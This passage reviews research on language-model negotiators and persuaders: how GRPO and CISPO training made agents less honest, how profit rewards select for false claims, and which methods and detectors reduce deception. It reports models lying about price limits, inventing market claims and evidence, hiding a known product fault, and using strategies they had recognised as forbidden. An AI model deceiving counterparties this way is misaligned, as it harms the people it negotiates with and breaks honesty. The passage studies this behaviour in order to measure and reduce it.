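Miceli-Barone and colleagues give two explanations for the prices. The first is that informed agents are deceptive and uninformed ones are credulous, but this would favour the informed side, which contradicts their results. In their conclusion, they give a better explanation, which is that the informed side's misstatements aren't credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed side's opening price isn't scrutinised because it doesn't rest on any claim.

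The part about credibility fits the scores poorly. The judge rated the uninformed agents between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, so they were somewhat inclined to believe what they heard. The researchers also can't tell what the messages contributed, because they didn't repeat the experiment with the same offers and no messages.

Opening prices alone could produce the pattern, even if the messages had no effect. The average limits for rice are 1.65 for the seller and 2.55 for the buyer. Suppose each agent opens with the best price its partner might accept, and both then concede at the same speed. An informed seller asks 2.55, because it knows the buyer will refuse anything higher. An uninformed buyer bids 1.20, because the seller's limit could be that low. They meet at about 1.88, which gives the seller 25 per cent of the surplus, close to what the two Claude models got. If both agents know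 the limits, the buyer opens at 1.65 and the seller at 2.55. If neither does, they open at 1.20 and 3.00. In both cases they meet at 2.10, an even split, which is roughly what most of the models agreed on in those conditions.

One of the published transcripts follows this pattern. A buyer of bottled water knew that the seller would go as low as 3.03, but opened at 3.50. The seller didn't know the buyer's limit of 4.88 and opened at 4.75. They settled on 4.10, almost exactly halfway between the opening prices. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in bargaining over several issues. Language models understood their partner's preferences when told them, but this didn't reliably get them better deals, and opening offers largely determined the result.

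Knowing the partner's limit helps an agent most when it is prepared to hold out until the last round. The models usually settled earlier, after two to five rounds on average.

### What training changed

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran their training experiments on Qwen3-8B with its long written reasoning switched off. They trained it as a buyer or as a seller against a frozen copy, and the trained side always knew both limits. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, with zero for no deal and a negative reward for trading at a loss. They used GRPO, described in the previous section, and a variant called CISPO, which limits the size of updates differently. With both methods, they ranked the 16 negotiations over each item from worst to best and calculated the advantages from the ranks.

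They then compared the trained and untrained models on the same items with the same limits. These are the changes in the condition used for training, with prices and payoffs as fractions of the surplus:

| Trained side | Method | Price | Own payoff | Own honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
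| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Each trained agent moved the price in its own favour, and the judge rated each as less honest than before training. The CISPO seller pushed its average price above the buyer's limit, to the equivalent of about 2.57 for rice, where the limit is 2.55. This was possible only because the frozen buyer often agreed to lose money and the program didn't block these purchases.

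Training sometimes made sellers both less honest and less profitable. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained sellers' honesty fell even further, by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO, and their payoffs fell by 0.10 and 0.28 because they lost so many deals. The sellers had trained only with knowledge of the buyer's limit, and the habits they kept from that training lowered their payoffs when they didn't know it.

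Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. The two trained copies usually settled on prices that favoured the seller more than before, and they reached fewer deals. Because they bargained only over price, total welfare could fall only when talks failed. According to the paper's appendix, the loss reached 0.14 of the surplus when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer, and was 0.08 between two trained copies. By contrast, Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers on contracts with many terms, and some of those sellers raised the two sides' combined payoff, though the study didn't measure honesty.

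Joint training reduced honesty mostly in the seller. When neither copy knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer's score didn't change detectably with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO. The jointly trained GRPO buyer also got slightly lower prices from an untrained seller with no measurable loss of honesty, so a negotiator can become tougher without becoming less honest.

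### False statements, silence and hard offers

A rice seller that will accept no less than 1.20 can raise the price in several ways. It can make a false statement, such as claiming that the rice cost 1.80. It can withhold information by keeping quiet about its lowest price. Or it can make a hard offer by asking for 2.50 and conceding slowly. Most people accept the last two as part of bargaining, but not false statements.

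The honesty scale measures both withholding information and lying with a single score. An agent that stops disclosing its limit drops from 3 to 2 without saying anything untrue. A fall of about a third of a point in the average score could mean that one negotiation in three changed in this way, or that one in six went from silence to an outright lie.

Aggressive offers may also lower the honesty score. In one example, the jointly trained model is selling salt to a buyer whose limit, unknown to the seller, is 6.17. It writes that it is "looking for a fair price that benefits both parties" and asks for 7.00. They trade at 6.50, and the judge gives the seller 0 for honesty, the score for an outright lie about its limit. The untrained model wrote nearly the same thing, asked for 5.50 and scored 2. The paper includes only the first of the two rounds, so a false claim may have followed. But Miceli-Barone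 and colleagues observe that the language stayed bland while the offers became extreme. At least part of the measured loss of honesty may therefore reflect a change in prices.

The scores of the untrained partners show a similar problem. When only the buyer was trained, the seller's honesty score fell by about 0.1 in some conditions, although its weights hadn't changed. Either the seller behaved differently with a tougher buyer, or the judge scored the seller differently because the buyer was tougher. The drop is much smaller than the trained buyer's own, but it means that an agent's honesty score depends partly on its partner.

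Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, counted the behaviours separately. They trained Qwen3-4B as a buyer in the Craigslist game that He and colleagues created, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning:

- **Silence.** The untrained buyer mentioned its private target price in 52.7 per cent of its messages. After imitation, it did so in 1.0 per cent.
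- **Hard offers.** The share of opening offers below the target rose from 3 to 71 per cent after imitation and to 78 per cent after reinforcement learning.
- **Claims about the market.** References to market prices or comparable goods rose from 3.7 to 29.6 per cent of messages after imitation. The buyer had no information about comparable prices, and the researchers acknowledge that it made some of these references up.

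The model became tougher mostly through silence and low offers, neither of which is deceptive. For example, the untrained buyer of an item listed at $275 opened at its target of $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150, then $165, refused $250 and paid $190. The model began making the unsupported market claims during imitation, before it received any reward for profit, so reward isn't the only possible source of false statements. Reinforcement learning increased talk of final offers and firm limits to 13.3 per cent of messages.

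Silence can also do harm. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), language models sold goods that they knew had a transmission fault, and all of them withheld this fact when it threatened the sale. A buyer can bargain well without knowing the seller's lowest price, but may pay far too much without knowing about the fault. These models had no special training for profit, and larger ones did not lie more.

### How a reward for profit can favour lies

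A reward based on price doesn't depend on whether the agent's statements are true. Suppose a seller bargains over the same rice eight times and falsely claims in four of them that it cost 1.80. If those four earn an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.4, GRPO makes most of what the seller wrote in those four more likely, including the claim. This happens even if the claim had no effect and the higher reward came from higher asking prices in the same negotiations. For the same reason, the seller becomes less likely to truthfully disclose a low limit if doing so tends to accompany lower prices.

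A partner whose weights are frozen never learns to ignore such claims, and an agent that lies has no reputation to lose in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' one-shot games.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of selection more closely in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models played a prosecutor arguing historical criminal cases to a juror, another language model, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. The reward was the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a sceptical juror, 100 steps of GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's average reward from 0.49 to 0.86, and its invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

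The researchers then checked which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with greater success in 8,800 conversations, after controlling for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure to change one's belief were among the most successful, but so were some honest strategies, such as logical argument. Agents could therefore earn the reward without lying, but lies that worked were rewarded like any other successful method, so training could settle on whichever method was easiest to find.

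Some of these false claims may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues presented invented claims to the models and asked whether the claims were true. As training progressed, the models more often labeled the same false claims true. Training could therefore make a negotiator less truthful partly by making it worse at distinguishing facts from claims it has made up.

Whether lying helps in bargaining is less clear. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiations between language models and found that agents that lied more than their partners got slightly more of the surplus. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in lying was correlated with a share 1.86 percentage points larger. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), models allowed to deceive made more things up but did not win more often. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' comparison of their untrained models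 can't show whether lying helps, because each model bargained with itself and nearly always reached a deal. Its average payoff over both roles therefore had to be about half the surplus, however honest it was.

### Training that keeps or improves honesty

Other studies found no loss of honesty. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an untrained model with an incentive to deceive did so 51 per cent of the time. Training that favoured good business outcomes produced no clear increase. The estimates rose by up to 8 points, but the margin of error on the original rate was about 7, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Fine-tuning for honesty lowered the rate to 40 per cent. Training can also change how often lies succeed. In one test condition, fine-tuning on conversations graded for deception raised the success rate of lies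 from 41 per cent to about 77, even when the grading was meant to favour honesty.

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on games in which some players have hidden roles. Imitating winning moves made the model more truthful outside the games. In a separate test, the share of conversations containing outright falsehoods fell from 62 to 47 per cent. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model favoured accusations that the game record couldn't refute over factual claims that others could check. A rule against provable falsehoods might therefore lead a negotiator to make more claims that nobody can verify, such as that it has a better offer elsewhere.

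Instructions to pursue a goal don't always increase deception either. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that models told to maximise their score in Deal or No Deal misled their partners markedly less than they did without that instruction.

The same researchers also trained for honesty directly. Their measure looks at what the listener ends up believing:

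M = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n.

Here φ is the list of true facts, b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's n messages, and ‖ ‖ adds up the differences over all the facts. If a buyer is unsure whether a house has a garage (a belief of 0.5) and becomes certain of a garage that doesn't exist, the sum grows by 0.5. The measure therefore catches messages that create a false impression without a literal lie. Its correlation with human ratings of deception was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

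Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to persuade a buyer to view a house while keeping this measure low. Their best model lowered the measure to 0.11, from 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, but its task score fell from 0.53 to 0.40. They say this was no significant sacrifice, although the score fell by about a quarter. A simpler method, training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations, lowered the measure to 0.25 and kept the task score at 0.52. The measure covers only facts about the house, so a seller trained this way could still keep its lowest price private and make hard offers.

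Wei and colleagues tried several ways to reduce their prosecutor model's use of forbidden strategies. Defining these strategies in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training. The model sometimes recognised in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden just before using it. Teaching the model to recognise invented claims made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it still used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

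A direct penalty worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that a judge model found, which cut the number of these strategies by more than half. When training started from honest demonstrations by GPT-5.4-mini, the reduction reached 72 per cent for the 4B model and 61 per cent for the 8B model. However, the 4B model gained less persuasiveness. Its effect on the juror grew by 31 per cent during this training, compared with about 76 per cent when it was rewarded for persuasion alone. The penalty also reduced pressure tactics more than distortions of fact. A developer using the penalty would also need a judge that could tell false statements from hard offers, or the agent would learn to bargain less hard.

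### Offers that are too good to be true

Another approach protects the recipient instead of changing the speaker. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector for deceptive proposals in Diplomacy. It uses Cicero's payoff estimates to compare what the proposer promises with what the proposal could lead to.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to make the move âᵢ and promises to make the move âⱼ in return. Without the proposal, Italy would play aᵢ, and Austria might really intend to play aⱼ. With uᵢ as the value to Italy and uⱼ as the value to Austria, the detector calculates three quantities:

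- bait, the gain Italy expects from agreeing if Austria keeps its promise: uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)
- switch, the loss to Italy if it agrees and Austria breaks the promise: uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)
- edge, what Austria gains by tricking Italy into agreeing: uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

If Italy's value is 20 under its own plan, 26 when both follow the proposal and 12 when Austria breaks its promise, the bait is 6 (26 − 20) and the switch is 14 (26 − 12). A small neural network takes these numbers and the text of the message as input and outputs whether to flag the message.

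In a test on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies, the detector flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly. Its precision was therefore 95 per cent, but it caught only 24 per cent of the lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model given the message, the state of the board and Cicero's predicted moves, caught 55 per cent of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of its flags were correct. On a larger collection that included games with Cicero, about 73 per cent of the detector's flags were correct.

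Two thirds of the lies the detector missed contained no proposal that the program could extract. These included false excuses and insincere declarations of loyalty. The same limitation would matter in haggling over a price. The detector could help a buyer assess a promise of early delivery, because the buyer can work out what early delivery is worth and how much it would lose if the seller broke the promise. But a seller who claims that the rice cost 1.80 isn't promising to do anything, and the rice is worth the same to the buyer whether or not the claim is true.
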